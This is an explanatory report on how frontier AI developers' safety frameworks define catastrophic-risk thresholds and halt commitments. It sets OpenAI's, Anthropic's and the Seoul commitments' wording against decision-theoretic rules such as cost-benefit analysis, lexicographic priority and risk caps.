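# Absolute risk thresholds in frontier AI developers' safety commitments and how they are applied

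## What it means to treat a risk threshold as absolute

Companies that train the most capable AI models, known as frontier models, publish policies for managing the risk that such a model contributes to a catastrophe, such as a biological attack or a cyberattack on industrial systems. Most of these policies contain thresholds, each describing a dangerous ability or a level of risk. The developer commits to taking certain steps before it further trains or releases a model that reaches a threshold. Some of the wording is categorical. For example, the second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (15 April 2025) says to "halt further development" of a model at the highest level, called Critical.

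On their own, those three words look like a limit that applies whatever the model might be worth to OpenAI or its users, but the surrounding text is looser. The halt lasts only until OpenAI has "specified" safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard, and the instruction appears in a table column headed "guidelines". Elsewhere in the document, OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached Critical. Whether the clause is absolute depends on what "absolute" means. It can mean that a limit applies regardless of what competitors do, that no benefit can outweigh it, or that nobody can waive or rewrite it.

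### How thresholds and safeguards fit together

A framework is a developer's published policy for managing catastrophic risk. Examples are Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. OpenAI also has a *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets its legal duties in California and the European Union.

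Frameworks can set limits on a model's capabilities or on the risk it poses. A capability threshold describes something a model can do, such as helping a person with basic technical training to make a known biological weapon. A risk threshold limits the likelihood and severity of harm, whatever the model's abilities. A model can cross a capability threshold while posing little risk. For example, a model that can coach a novice through making a pathogen has crossed the capability threshold wherever it is running, but if it runs on an isolated server and only a handful of vetted researchers have access, the chance that it leads to an epidemic may be very small.

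Those two situations differ in their safeguards, the measures that lower the chance that a capability causes harm. In a February update on its voluntary commitments, OpenAI (2025) listed refusals, data redaction, usage policies, monitoring, enforcement and alerts to partners. Protecting the model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, is also a safeguard, because a thief who has the weights can undo the training that makes the model refuse dangerous requests. Which safeguards matter most depends on the stage of a model's life. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published in November, OpenAI described relying mainly on monitoring and sandboxes (closed computing environments) during training, and more on the model's own alignment and system-level controls once people outside the research teams use the model.

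Residual risk is the risk that remains once safeguards are in place. Under the 2025 framework, OpenAI staff assess it in a Safeguards Report. The Safety Advisory Group, a body of senior employees, reviews the report and makes a recommendation, and the company's leadership decides.

These pieces form an if-then commitment, under which a developer whose model can do X must have safeguards Y in place before training it further or releasing it. Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) gives an example involving weapons. The developer first picks a "tripwire" ability, in this case the ability to advise a malicious person well enough to give him a substantial chance, for instance more than 10 per cent, of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. The imagined attacker has perhaps a college education, $50,000 and six months, but no deep expertise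 in the subject. If a model has this ability, the developer must ensure that determined users reliably fail to get such advice from it and that terrorists are highly unlikely to obtain its weights. A developer that cannot do both should not deploy the model, or even store it, until it can.

Evaluators can't test a model by asking volunteers to build and release a weapon, so they use easier substitutes, such as harmless laboratory tasks that resemble the hardest steps, or written questions in biology and chemistry. A model that fails an easier test is unlikely to pass the real one, but a model that passes may or may not have the dangerous ability. Some developers therefore leave a buffer and act when test results suggest that a model is near the tripwire.

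An if-then commitment is therefore categorical in form, but how much it restrains a developer depends on judgements about whether the model has reached X and whether Y is good enough. A developer that defined Y loosely can keep its promise to the letter and still run a large risk. A developer can also take costs and benefits into account without breaking the commitment. The Carnegie Endowment essay argues that whether any such commitment is wise depends on the specifics of the risk, and its example assumes a version whose benefits exceed its costs. On that approach, the developer weighs costs against benefits when it writes the rule and need not do so again each time a model reaches X.

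### Three senses of "absolute"

The distinctions below are this report's own, and no developer draws them. They are meant to keep readers from assuming that a framework that is strict in one respect is strict in all of them.

**Total risk.** A limit can apply to all the risk a model poses or only to its marginal risk, which is the risk it adds to some baseline. For example, if a rival has already released a model that can coach a novice through making a weapon, a second model with the same ability may add little risk because attackers can already use the first. A limit on marginal risk would then allow the developer to release the second model, but a limit on total risk would forbid it regardless of what the rival has released.

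How absolute a threshold is depends largely on whether its baseline can move. OpenAI's High threshold for biology, one level below Critical, compares the help a model provides with the help available from tools in 2021. This measure is relative, but its reference point is fixed, so a competitor's release in 2026 does not make OpenAI's model look safer. The same framework also uses a moving baseline when the Safety Advisory Group judges whether safeguards suffice, because the group considers the risk that other companies' models already create.

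A limit is absolute in one sense if no benefit, such as revenue, a medical discovery or national advantage, can outweigh a breach of it. OpenAI's 2025 framework comes fairly close to this on paper. It names four things on which the Safety Advisory Group bases its judgement of the safeguards, and the benefits of release are not among them: the model's level of capability, the associated risks of severe harm, the effectiveness of the safeguards, and the baseline risk from other deployments. However, the framework requires safeguards to "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and a reader cannot tell from "sufficiently" how much risk is acceptable or whether the model's value influences the answer. The group must also try to recommend steps that are as "targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still mitigating the risk.

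Treating a threshold as absolute means, in part, that no one can set it aside, either by using an exemption in the text or by changing the text. A Carnegie Endowment essay describes "escape clauses", under which a developer may stop keeping its commitments if a rival that never adopted them is close to building more capable models. A developer can also rewrite a threshold before a model reaches it, which breaks no rule but means the old limit never constrained that model.

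A threshold can be absolute in any one of these senses and in neither of the others:

- *Total risk only.* The Carnegie Endowment's tripwire concerns what an attacker could achieve with the model, whatever rivals have released. When the essay turns to open models, whose weights anyone can download, it nevertheless allows that a risk may be too small to justify giving up the benefits of open release. The limit ignores competitors, but it yields to a large enough benefit, and escape clauses may suspend it.
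- *No trade-off only.* On 30 November 2026 OpenAI published an essay on human control of AI. As Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* (2026) reports, the company would prefer to forgo superintelligence altogether if the only way to build it meant that people lost control of their future. No benefit, on that statement, could buy the loss of control. Yet the essay's proposed limits on how intelligent AI may become are "evolving limits", set relative to people and open to change as confidence in safety techniques grows.
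- *No exception only.* No published framework supplies a case, so the example has to be invented. Imagine a law that no one could waive or amend, under which a developer may release a model only if its benefits exceed the harm it adds to that from models already on the market. The rule would bind everyone for ever, and it would consist entirely of a trade-off measured against a moving baseline.

OpenAI's halt clause does not pass all three tests. It is mixed on total risk, because the framework lets OpenAI adjust its safeguards, under conditions, after another developer has released a comparable system without comparable protection. It is strict in form on trade-offs, because it has no exemption for valuable models. It is weakest on exceptions and revision, because as the table words it, OpenAI need only specify a standard, which it writes itself, to end the halt. The main text also requires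 a Critical model to have safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk during development, so specifying the standard would not by itself make continued training permissible. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical commentary, concluded that the policy "isn't much of a commitment" and that OpenAI had not yet figured out its response to Critical capabilities.

*OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported on 18 August that the company was rewriting its framework after a model called Astra had come near the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* designated Astra the company's first model to meet that threshold.

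A developer can revise its thresholds without weakening them. In 2024 the science of testing AI models for dangerous abilities was about a year old, and according to the Carnegie Endowment essay, many tests and safeguards could look ill-conceived after another year or two. A developer that could never amend its thresholds would be stuck with its early mistakes, including limits that were too lax. The objection to free amendment is that a promise matters most when it becomes hard to keep, which is also when the developer has the most reason to rewrite it. The direction and timing of a change are therefore more informative than the fact that a developer made one.

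### From Anthropic's first policy to the Seoul commitments

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea of such policies in 2023. Anthropic published the first one in September of that year. Its Responsible Scaling Policy used "AI safety levels", loosely modelled on the US government's biosafety levels for handling dangerous biological materials. Each level brought stricter requirements. The third required Anthropic to make theft of the model weights unlikely for non-state attackers and expensive for state attackers, and to put strong protections against misuse in place. Anthropic also committed to pausing deployment and development where necessary to meet these requirements.

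OpenAI followed on 18 December 2023 with a trial version of its own policy, the *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*. It planned to run the same tests on each model with and without safeguards, and to score both versions as Low, Medium, High or Critical. It could deploy only models that scored Medium or below with safeguards in place, and could continue to develop only those that scored High or below. Because this limit applied to the score after mitigation, it was closer to a cap on residual risk than the 2025 thresholds are. A halt would end when tests showed that the score had fallen.

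The beta was less rigid than its two baselines suggest. Work to make a model safer could continue during a halt on development. Restricting a model to trusted parties could lower its score, so a model too dangerous for the public could still reach selected customers. OpenAI called pausing a "last resort" that might be necessary. Its chief executive or a delegate made the decisions, and the board could overrule them. OpenAI restated both baselines in its February 2025 update, then in April replaced them with the current High and Critical capability thresholds and dropped the Low and Medium levels.

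At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, sixteen companies signed a shared set of commitments, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which the Carnegie Endowment essay reproduces. They agreed to publish frameworks by the next summit, due in France in 2025. Each company would set thresholds at which a model's severe risks would be "intolerable" unless adequately mitigated, explain how it chose them, and develop or deploy a model further only if it assessed that the residual risk would stay below them. "In the extreme", the signatories commit "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they cannot keep the risks below the thresholds.

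This promise comes closer to an absolute limit than any other early wording. It covers development as well as release, and it has no exemption for valuable models or for pressure from competitors. Its weakness is that each signatory sets its own threshold. A company may choose a high threshold, define it against a baseline, or change it later. Meta, for example, ties its thresholds to how far frontier AI would "uniquely enable" an attack scenario, so its limit is relative from the start. The signatories also had no agreed standard to adopt. The March edition of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) notes that there is no consensus on what counts as an acceptable level of risk.

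Four more companies later joined the Seoul commitments. By December 2025, METR counted twelve developers with published frameworks: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA. It did not count similar documents published by IBM and Samsung. Nine of the twelve frameworks contained capability thresholds, nine set conditions for halting deployment, and eight set conditions for halting development. Cohere's framework set no conditions for halting either. All twelve contained provisions for updating the policy.

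## Three decision rules: cost-benefit, lexicographic and risk cap

The Seoul signatories promised to keep severe risks below a threshold, with no exemption for valuable models. A company that instead released a model whenever the expected good exceeded the expected harm would need no threshold. Decision theory, the formal study of choice under uncertainty, defines the difference between these approaches precisely. Long before frontier AI frameworks existed, economists studied this difference to understand investors who fear ruin, and philosophers studied it to understand moral theories that forbid certain acts whatever the consequences.

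### The rules stated formally

Suppose a developer must choose one of several options, such as releasing a model, releasing it with restrictions, or withholding it. For each option *a*, let B(a) be the expected benefit and H(a) the expected harm, both measured in lives. (An expected value is an average over possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities.) Let S be the smallest harm that counts as a catastrophe, and q(a) the probability that option *a* leads to harm of at least S.

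- Cost-benefit rule: choose the option with the highest B(a) − H(a).
- Lexicographic rule: choose the option with the lowest q(a). If several options tie for the lowest, choose the one among them with the highest B(a).
- Risk cap: discard every option for which q(a) is greater than a fixed limit p₀. From the rest, choose the one with the highest B(a).

Under the lexicographic rule and the cap, B(a) must be the benefit minus any damage that falls short of S, such as the damage from helping with petty fraud. Otherwise a developer following either rule would ignore every harm smaller than a catastrophe.

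The cost-benefit rule is a simple form of expected utility theory, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* describes as the orthodox theory of choice under uncertainty. The theory assigns each possible outcome a number, its utility. An option's expected utility is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by the outcome's probability. The cost-benefit rule also assumes that utility is proportional to the number of lives saved, which the theory does not require. Someone could accept the theory and still count a disaster that kills a million people as more than a million times worse than a single death.

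Under the lexicographic rule, the benefits of a model matter only when two options carry exactly the same risk of catastrophe. The name comes from the way dictionaries order words, where the second letter matters only when two words share the first.

Finance has rules similar to both the lexicographic rule and the cap. In 1952 the economist A. D. Roy proposed a "safety first" rule for investors. *Roy's Safety‐First Portfolio Principle in Financial Risk Management of Disastrous Events* (Chiu, Wong and Li, 2012) describes an investor who chooses the portfolio with the lowest probability of disaster, provided that its expected final value is not below the disaster level. Roy's rule resembles the lexicographic rule in starting by minimising the risk. Later writers turned it into a cap. *Utility Analysis of Chance-Constrained Portfolio Selection* (Arzac, 1974) analyses an investor who maximises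 expected wealth on condition that the probability of ending up below a "survival" level is no greater than a fixed α. Among the portfolios that meet this condition, the investor considers safety again only to choose between those with the same expected wealth.

A risk cap does not need a numerical threshold, and AI developers rarely publish one. A panel can instead judge whether each option's safeguards are sufficient. The developer then discards every option whose safeguards are judged insufficient, however valuable, and compares the benefits of the rest. OpenAI's test of whether safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk of severe harm has this form. The panel's judgement replaces the comparison between q(a) and p₀, but because p₀ is unstated, the panel could apply a stricter standard to one model than to the next without anyone noticing. If a model's value influences the judgement, the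 panel is in effect using the cost-benefit rule.

### An invented example

In a hypothetical case, a company has built a model that would speed up medical research but might also help someone make a biological weapon. The company can release the model as it is, release it with safeguards that cut the risk tenfold but also block much of the useful research, or withhold it.

| Option | Expected lives saved | Chance of one million deaths | Expected deaths | Net lives saved |
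|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmitigated release | 200 | 1 in 10,000 | 100 | 100 |
| Mitigated release | 50 | 1 in 100,000 | 10 | 40 |
| Withholding | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Under the cost-benefit rule, the company releases the model without mitigation, because that option has the highest net benefit, 100. A risk cap of 1 in 100,000 rules out that option, so the company releases the model with mitigation, which is the better of the remaining two. The lexicographic rule requires the company to withhold the model, because only withholding carries no risk.

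Cost-benefit analysis can give the same answer as the cap if it counts the catastrophe as worse than its death toll. Arzac, building on a result by Harry Markowitz, showed that anyone who cares only about expected value and the probability of ruin, and who accepts expected utility theory, must in effect attach a fixed penalty to ruin. If the company counted the catastrophe as equivalent to two million deaths, unmitigated release would score 0 and mitigated release 30, so it would choose mitigation. But a large enough benefit can outweigh the penalty. If unmitigated release would save 2,000 lives instead of 200, the company would choose it, whereas the cap would still exclude it.

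### Zero risk and the continuity axiom

In the example, the lexicographic rule would require withholding even if unmitigated release saved a million lives in expectation and the chance of catastrophe were one in a trillion. This is a serious problem for the rule because, as Huemer (2010) points out in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, nearly every claim that could be true has a nonzero probability on anyone's evidence. A developer that applied the rule strictly could release even a spelling checker only if releasing it was as safe as releasing nothing.

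Huemer criticizes theories on which some considerations outweigh any amount of a lesser good. He argues that such a theory can handle risk in three ways. It can forbid any act with a nonzero chance of violating the higher consideration, which leaves people able to do very little. It can apply only when a violation is certain, which is almost never. Or it can set a probability threshold, which amounts to a risk cap and has its own problems.

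The lexicographic rule distinguishes between larger and smaller risks of catastrophe, which it could not do if it treated a catastrophe as infinitely bad. Any positive probability multiplied by an infinite harm gives an infinite expected harm, so mitigated and unmitigated release would come out equally bad. Martin Smith, in *How to Model Lexical Priority*, illustrates the problem with a doctor who must choose between medicines that have different chances of killing the patient. If the harms are infinite, the doctor has no reason to prefer the safest. Smith instead gives each option a list of scores. In the invented example, with catastrophe scores first and benefits second, the lists are (−0.0001, 200) for unmitigated release, (−0.00001, 50) for mitigated release and (0, 0) for withholding. The rule compares the first entries and uses the second only to break a tie, so it ranks withholding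 first, mitigated release second and unmitigated release last.

The lexicographic rule also violates the continuity axiom of expected utility theory, which requires that very small changes in probability not turn a forbidden choice into a permitted one. Suppose that releasing the model saves 200 lives. The rule requires the company to release it if the risk is zero, but to withhold it if the risk is even one in a trillion. The cost-benefit rule has no such jump. At a risk of 1 in 5,000, the 200 lives saved equal the 200 expected deaths, and near that point the two options differ by only a few lives.

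A defender of the lexicographic rule can reject the continuity axiom. Smith notes that many people think a minor benefit never justifies a gamble on a severe loss, at any odds, and that a person with this view may satisfy all the other standard axioms. Such preferences are unusual but not incoherent, which answers the charge of irrationality. But the rule still prevents a developer from releasing even a spelling checker, because no benefit can justify any added risk of a severe loss, however small.

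To deal with the paralysis, Smith uses an idea he credits to the philosopher Chad Lee-Stronach, that a decision-maker may ignore risks below some small probability, known as a de minimis threshold. If the company ignores any risk under 1 in 50,000, mitigated release counts as free of catastrophic risk, ties with withholding on that criterion, and is chosen for its benefits. The amended rule then gives the same answer as the cap. The two rules differ when every option's risk is too high, because the lexicographic rule selects the least dangerous option while the cap rules out all of them. In an example from Arzac's paper, no portfolio of two particular assets satisfies a cap on the probability of ruin below 35 per cent.

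A fixed risk cap also violates the continuity axiom. Arzac observes that under such a cap no increase in expected wealth, however large, can compensate for a small increase in the permitted risk, and that this contradicts the independence axiom as well. Independence requires that a person who prefers X to Y also prefer a lottery that offers some chance of X to an otherwise identical lottery that offers Y instead.

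The invented example shows how a cap violates independence. Suppose the company cannot mitigate the risk and must either release the model as it is or withhold it. A cap of 1 in 100,000 forbids release, because the risk is 1 in 10,000. But the company could shuffle ten cards, one of them marked, and release the model only if it drew the marked card. The overall chance of catastrophe would then be 1 in 100,000, which satisfies the cap, and the expected saving would be 20 lives, which beats withholding. The cap therefore requires the company to draw a card, even though it forbids the release that would follow if the card were marked. The natural answer is to apply the cap at the moment of release, after the draw, when the risk is again 1 in 10,000. A workable cap therefore has to specify when to measure the risk as well as how much risk is acceptable.

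### Ten releases at the limit

Several releases can each stay under a risk cap while their combined risk exceeds it. If a developer makes ten releases, each with an independent 1 in 100,000 chance of catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − (1 − 0.00001)¹⁰, or almost exactly 1 in 10,000. The cap excluded a single unmitigated release with that same risk.

Jackson and Smith (2006), in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty*, raised this problem for moral theories that contain absolute prohibitions. In their example, two skiers on different paths are each about to set off an avalanche that will kill ten people, and a marksman can save each group only by shooting the skier who threatens it. Under his moral theory, the marksman should kill a skier who intends murder but is absolutely forbidden to kill one who is merely oblivious, and he cannot tell which they are. If the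 theory allows a 5 per cent chance of killing an innocent skier, and each skier has a 4 per cent chance of being innocent, he may shoot either one. But the chance that at least one of the two is innocent is 7.84 per cent, so the theory forbids him to shoot both, even though it permits each shot on its own.

Huemer generalises the complaint. If it is right to do A whether or not one does B, and right to do B whether or not one does A, then it should be right to do both. Cost-benefit reasoning satisfies this principle when the releases are independent. Ten mitigated releases carry a combined risk of about 1 in 10,000 but save 500 lives in expectation. Each release has a net expected benefit, and the ten together have a net expected gain of about 400 lives.

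Perhaps the cap should cover the whole series of releases. The developer could divide an annual limit among them, so that ten releases under a limit of 1 in 100,000 would each have to stay near 1 in a million. Huemer rejects the same approach for criminal courts. Even a very cautious standard of proof, applied in millions of trials, makes it nearly certain that some court convicts an innocent person, so a cap on the total risk across trials would forbid almost any justice system. The standard for one defendant would also depend on irrelevant history. A juror who had once convicted someone with a 4 per cent chance of innocence might have to demand more certainty in the next trial.

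These objections are weaker against an AI company than against a court, because a developer makes far fewer releases than a large country holds trials, and a single management can plan them as a series. It still seems odd to hold December's model to a stricter standard than January's only because the company had already made many releases that year. Someone also has to decide what counts as one release. Ten simple updates to the same model may share a single weakness, so that their risks overlap and total well below ten times the risk of one.

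Aboodi, Borer and Enoch (2008), in *Deontology, individualism, and uncertainty, a reply to Jackson and Smith*, defend thresholds differently. They argue that the paradox disappears if a prohibition rests on what each person is entitled to object to. On this view, the risk to each skier matters separately, and the marksman may shoot both because neither faces more than a 4 per cent chance of suffering an injustice.

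A cap on each person's risk may work for skiers, but it is a poor fit for catastrophes that could strike anyone. In the invented example, a million deaths spread at random over eight billion people would give each person a 1 in 8,000 chance of dying if the catastrophe occurred. The chance that it occurs is 1 in 10,000, so each person's overall risk is 1 in 80 million. To exclude the unmitigated release, the cap would have to be lower than that, and it would then also exclude many trivial risks to individuals. Huemer gives an extreme case of the same fault. Under a limit of 10 per cent per person, a soldier may not shoot one man who has a 10.1 per cent chance of being innocent, but he may let a computer pick one of ten cities at random and destroy it, killing a million innocent people for certain. Huemer adds that the paradox returns whenever several acts endanger the same individual. Successive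 AI models endanger largely the same population.

Tarsney, in *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists*, would judge each choice on its own and deny that the series has any separate moral status. He admits that this view has a drawback, because if the marksman could kill both skiers only with a single bullet, he would face one choice with a risk of 7.84 per cent and would have to let twenty people die, although he would have been permitted to kill both skiers with separate shots. Applied to AI companies, this approach would invite evasion. A developer whose model carries a risk of 1 in 10,000 could release it to ten groups of customers in turn and treat each release as a separate decision with a risk of 1 in 100,000.

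Dividing up the harm has the same effect as dividing up the releases. Smith imagines a heap of ten million pills, ten of them poisoned and the rest painkillers, and a person who ignores risks below 1 in 5 million. The chance of handing a friend a poisoned pill is 1 in a million, which is too high to ignore. But the chance of handing over any particular poisoned pill is only 1 in 10 million, so a person who considers the ten poisoned pills separately can ignore every one. A developer might similarly divide a biological catastrophe into twenty routes of attack and find that each is within the limit. The cap's formula avoids this because q(a) is the probability of harm of at least S by any route, but a developer that assesses each danger separately must still add up the results.

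Smith's solution is to judge whether a risk is negligible by how abnormal the outcome would be, meaning how much special explanation it would need if it happened, rather than by its probability. A fatal crash on a short drive by a sober driver in a sound car would need explaining, perhaps by a brake failure. Handing over a poisoned pill from a heap that contains ten of them would need no explanation. This is true of each of the ten pills, so splitting the outcome by pill doesn't make the risk negligible. Smith's test gives some support to the version of the cap without numbers. A panel might reasonably ask whether a catastrophe would require a surprising failure of the safeguards or would be the sort of thing to expect from them.

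### Just above and just below the line

A cap treats nearly identical risks very differently. Suppose the company could release its model in one of two forms. The basic form has a 1.0 in 100,000 chance of causing the catastrophe and saves 50 lives, while the extended form has a 1.1 in 100,000 chance and saves 190. Expected deaths are 10 for the basic form and 11 for the extended one. A cap of 1 in 100,000 allows only the basic form, so the company forgoes saving another 140 lives to avoid one expected death.

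The Stanford Encyclopedia asks what principle could place the cliff edge at a maximum acceptable risk of 0.1 per cent and not 0.2 or 0.01. Tarsney tries to answer this for moral prohibitions, using stochastic dominance. One option stochastically dominates another when it is at least as likely to reach any given level of value, and more likely to reach some level. Choosing a dominated option is hard to justify on any view.

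In Tarsney's example, a man has tickets to a game but may have promised to help a friend paint her house that afternoon. Tarsney ranks the outcomes from worst to best as breaking a promise, painting when there was no promise, enjoying the game when there was no promise, and keeping a real promise. Given this ranking, painting dominates the game exactly when the probability of a promise is at least one half. That threshold follows from the ranking, so nobody had to pick it. However, a limit of one half would be far too lax for a million deaths. Tarsney concedes that it looks too lax even for a judge with a 49 per cent chance of punishing an innocent person, and he leaves room for stricter limits on other grounds. His argument shows that a sharp threshold need not be arbitrary, but it doesn't give a developer a reason to choose 1 in 100,000.

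Arzac recommends examining the trade-off before setting the cap. An investor works out the best portfolio at every possible cap and sees how much each relaxation gains. For the company in the original example, raising the cap from zero to 1 in 100,000 saves 50 lives and adds 10 expected deaths. Raising it further to 1 in 10,000 saves another 150 lives and adds another 90 expected deaths. The company might reasonably stop at 1 in 100,000 if it thinks its risk estimates are poor. But repeating the exercise for every model would replace the cap with a cost-benefit analysis that produces a different number each time.

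Another approach, which the Stanford Encyclopedia describes, avoids a sharp cutoff by limiting how much the benefits can count. Suppose that the value of lives saved can approach 100 units but never exceed it, however many people benefit, and that killing an innocent person counts as minus 1,000. No number of lives saved could then justify a certain killing, but a large enough number could justify a risk of up to 10 per cent, with more lives needed as the risk rises. This requires each further life saved to count for less than the one before. Smith objects that this places different values on the wellbeing of different people. A developer would also have trouble explaining it to the patients whose lives counted least.

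### Why a cost-benefit reasoner might still adopt a cap

Huemer thinks the simplest way out of these paradoxes is to give up absolute priorities and let the weight of a possible wrong rise in proportion to its probability. Anyone who agrees will think the right choice is the one with the best balance of expected good and harm. That does not mean a company should tell its staff to calculate that balance for each model. The Stanford Encyclopedia distinguishes a criterion of right, which defines the best choice, from a decision procedure, a method people can use to find it. It adds that one can ask which procedure would be best to adopt for a range of future decisions. A fixed rule may do better than calculation with the figures people actually have, even if the rule would give the wrong answer with perfect figures.

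Estimates of very small probabilities are unreliable, and when the stakes are large a small error changes the result. If the true risk of unmitigated release could be anything from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000, the expected net result ranges from 190 lives saved to 800 lost. Some philosophers represent such ignorance as a set of probabilities with no single best estimate, which yields a range of expected values and often no clear winner. Suppose that mitigation always cuts the risk tenfold. Mitigated release then has the better expected result once the unmitigated risk exceeds 1 in 6,000. The company's estimate was 1 in 10,000, so an error of less than a factor of two would make mitigated release, the option chosen under the cap, better even by the cost-benefit standard.

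A numerical cap depends on the same unreliable probability estimates. Applying it only requires judging whether the risk is above or below a limit, but that doesn't make a probability of 1 in 100,000 any easier to establish. Capability thresholds reduce this problem because a developer can test a model's abilities more easily than it can estimate the chance of a catastrophe.

Commercial pressure is another reason for a fixed rule. The people who estimate a model's risks often work for the company that hopes to sell it, and even honest staff may lean towards the convenient answer. Suppose the true risk of unmitigated release is 1 in 4,000. Expected deaths are then 250 against 200 lives saved, so the company should not release the model unmitigated. If its staff underestimate the risk by a factor of three, they will expect about 83 deaths and recommend the release. They could reach the same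 recommendation by exaggerating the benefits. A cap prevents exaggerated benefits from changing the decision, because it excludes options that are too risky whatever their benefits. Staff could still underestimate the risk, which is a reason to have outsiders assess it.

Catastrophic harm is also irreversible, while delay usually isn't. A company that withholds a model in March can release it in June, but it cannot undo an epidemic or recall model weights that people have already downloaded. The simple calculation can therefore undervalue waiting. Suppose that three more months of tests would reveal with certainty whether the model would cause the catastrophe, and that the delay would reduce the lives saved from 200 to 150. Releasing now has a net value of 100, while testing and then releasing a safe model saves about 150. A perfect cost-benefit analysis would include the value of what the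 tests reveal, so irreversibility does not strictly require a fixed rule. In practice, though, the analyst may compare only releasing today with never releasing, and a rule that halts the process makes time for the tests.

Finally, outsiders can check compliance with a fixed rule more easily than they can check a cost-benefit judgement. Under an if-then commitment, an auditor can run the tests and inspect the safeguards. To check a claim that releasing a model saves 100 lives on balance, the auditor would have to redo the company's forecasts of medical progress and terrorism. This advantage also depends on how the company words the rule. If the rule states only a probability, compliance is very hard to verify afterwards, because a year without a catastrophe is to be expected whether the risk was 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 100,000.

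When the company's estimates are right, the cap leads to a worse outcome. In the example, mitigated release saves 60 fewer lives on net than unmitigated release. Whether the cap is worth that loss depends on how often the company's estimates would have misled it, and on whether the company follows the cap when doing so is inconvenient.

### The developer's own risk and the world's risk

Other companies may also release dangerous models, a risk the example has so far ignored. Suppose the invented company can either release its model without mitigations or withhold it. The chance that some developer's model leads to a million deaths is 2 in 10,000 if the company withholds its model, but 1.5 in 10,000 if it releases it, perhaps because customers abandon a more careless rival. The company's own model contributes 1 in 10,000 of the risk under release, so the risk from all other developers falls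 from 2 in 10,000 to roughly 0.5 in 10,000.

The correct choice now depends on whose risk the rule counts.

| Rule | Counting harm from the company's own model | Counting harm from all models |
|---|---|---|
| Cost-benefit | Release | Release |
| Lexicographic | Withhold | Release |
| Cap of 1 in 100,000 | Withhold | Neither option qualifies |

The lexicographic rule, which seemed the most cautious, favours releasing the unmitigated model when the rule is applied to the world as a whole, because total risk is 1.5 in 10,000 with the release and 2 in 10,000 without it. Arzac similarly noticed that an investor whose wealth is already below the survival level may do better by gambling than by doing nothing. A cap on the company's own contribution still forbids the release, since 1 in 10,000 is ten times the limit, even though more people can be expected to die if the model is withheld. A limit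 on marginal risk would permit the release, because its marginal risk is minus 0.5 in 10,000 compared with a world in which the company withholds the model.

Many moral philosophers would call the cap on one's own contribution an agent-centred constraint, meaning a reason not to do something oneself that is stronger than the reason to prevent others from doing it. On such a view, one should not kill even to prevent several killings by other people. Critics reply that the victims of an epidemic have no reason to care which company's model made it possible. Anthropic has used a version of the competitor argument about its own models.

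There is also a practical case for counting only one's own risk. The figure of 1.5 in 10,000 depends on a forecast of how rivals and their customers will react, and a company eager to release its model can easily convince itself of a favourable forecast. In the example, release has to cut the rivals' risk by 1 in 10,000 just to keep the total at 2 in 10,000. If it cuts their risk by only 0.5 in 10,000, the total rises to 2.5. Several companies might each believe that they are the careful developer whose presence makes the industry safer, and release their models for that reason.

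If each developer counts only its own risk, the problem of aggregation returns across companies. Twenty developers that each make one independent release at a cap of 1 in 100,000 would together create a risk of about 2 in 10,000, the same as in the world where the invented company withholds its model. Huemer considers a shared limit that includes the risks other people have taken, which he finds no more satisfactory. Under such a limit, one person's reckless act could make another person's later, careful act impermissible. Among AI developers, the first to release a dangerous model could use up the allowance for everyone else.

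## How the published frameworks define their thresholds

A risk cap needs a definition of catastrophe, a limit on its probability and a rule about when to measure the risk. AI developers usually express these in words, so how strict a threshold is depends on phrases such as "severe harm" and "meaningful assistance". Anthropic and OpenAI now use thresholds for different purposes.

OpenAI has two policies, the Preparedness Framework and the Frontier Governance Framework, which it added on 28 May 2026. OpenAI (2026) wrote that day that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks. In August, Constantin reported a rewrite of the Preparedness Framework, but OpenAI still linked to version 2, from April 2025, when it designated Astra as Critical on 1 September. Anthropic (2026) announced the third version of its policy on 24 February. The fourth revision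 since then, version 3.4 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), took effect on 8 July.

| Policy | Harm in view | Trigger | Required response | Benefits as a consideration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework v2, High | Death or grave injury of thousands, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage | Abilities that significantly increase an existing risk | Security controls during development; no deployment until safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk | Not among the stated grounds for judging safeguards |
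| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework v2, Critical | The same | Abilities that bring a meaningful risk of a qualitatively new threat | Halt development until OpenAI has specified Critical safeguards; sufficient safeguards during development | Not among the stated grounds for judging safeguards |
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | Severe harm, including more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in one incident | Residual risk above acceptable levels, judged with the help of risk tiers | No deployment unless OpenAI adds mitigations that sufficiently minimise the risk | Not part of the test for accepting residual risk |
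| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy v3.4 | Existential threats, destabilisation of global systems and similar harms | Four thresholds, covering weapons, misaligned AI and automated research | Anthropic maintains listed protections and reports on risk; it recommends stricter measures for the whole industry | Yes, in every Risk Report |

Anthropic describes its policy partly as a way to make sure that its models' benefits to the world exceed their costs. Every three to six months it publishes a Risk Report, in which it must explain whether and why it believes the benefits justify the risks. This is close to the cost-benefit rule. Anthropic must also use these reports to analyse the "absolute risk" that remains after mitigation, and to acknowledge when a model poses significant risks in absolute terms, even if it adds little to the risk from other companies' models. Anthropic has promised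 to report total risk but, apart from some commitments that depend on competitors, has not promised to keep it below a set level. Its previous policy, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), version 2.2, did contain a limit. It described a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept the risks "below acceptable levels".

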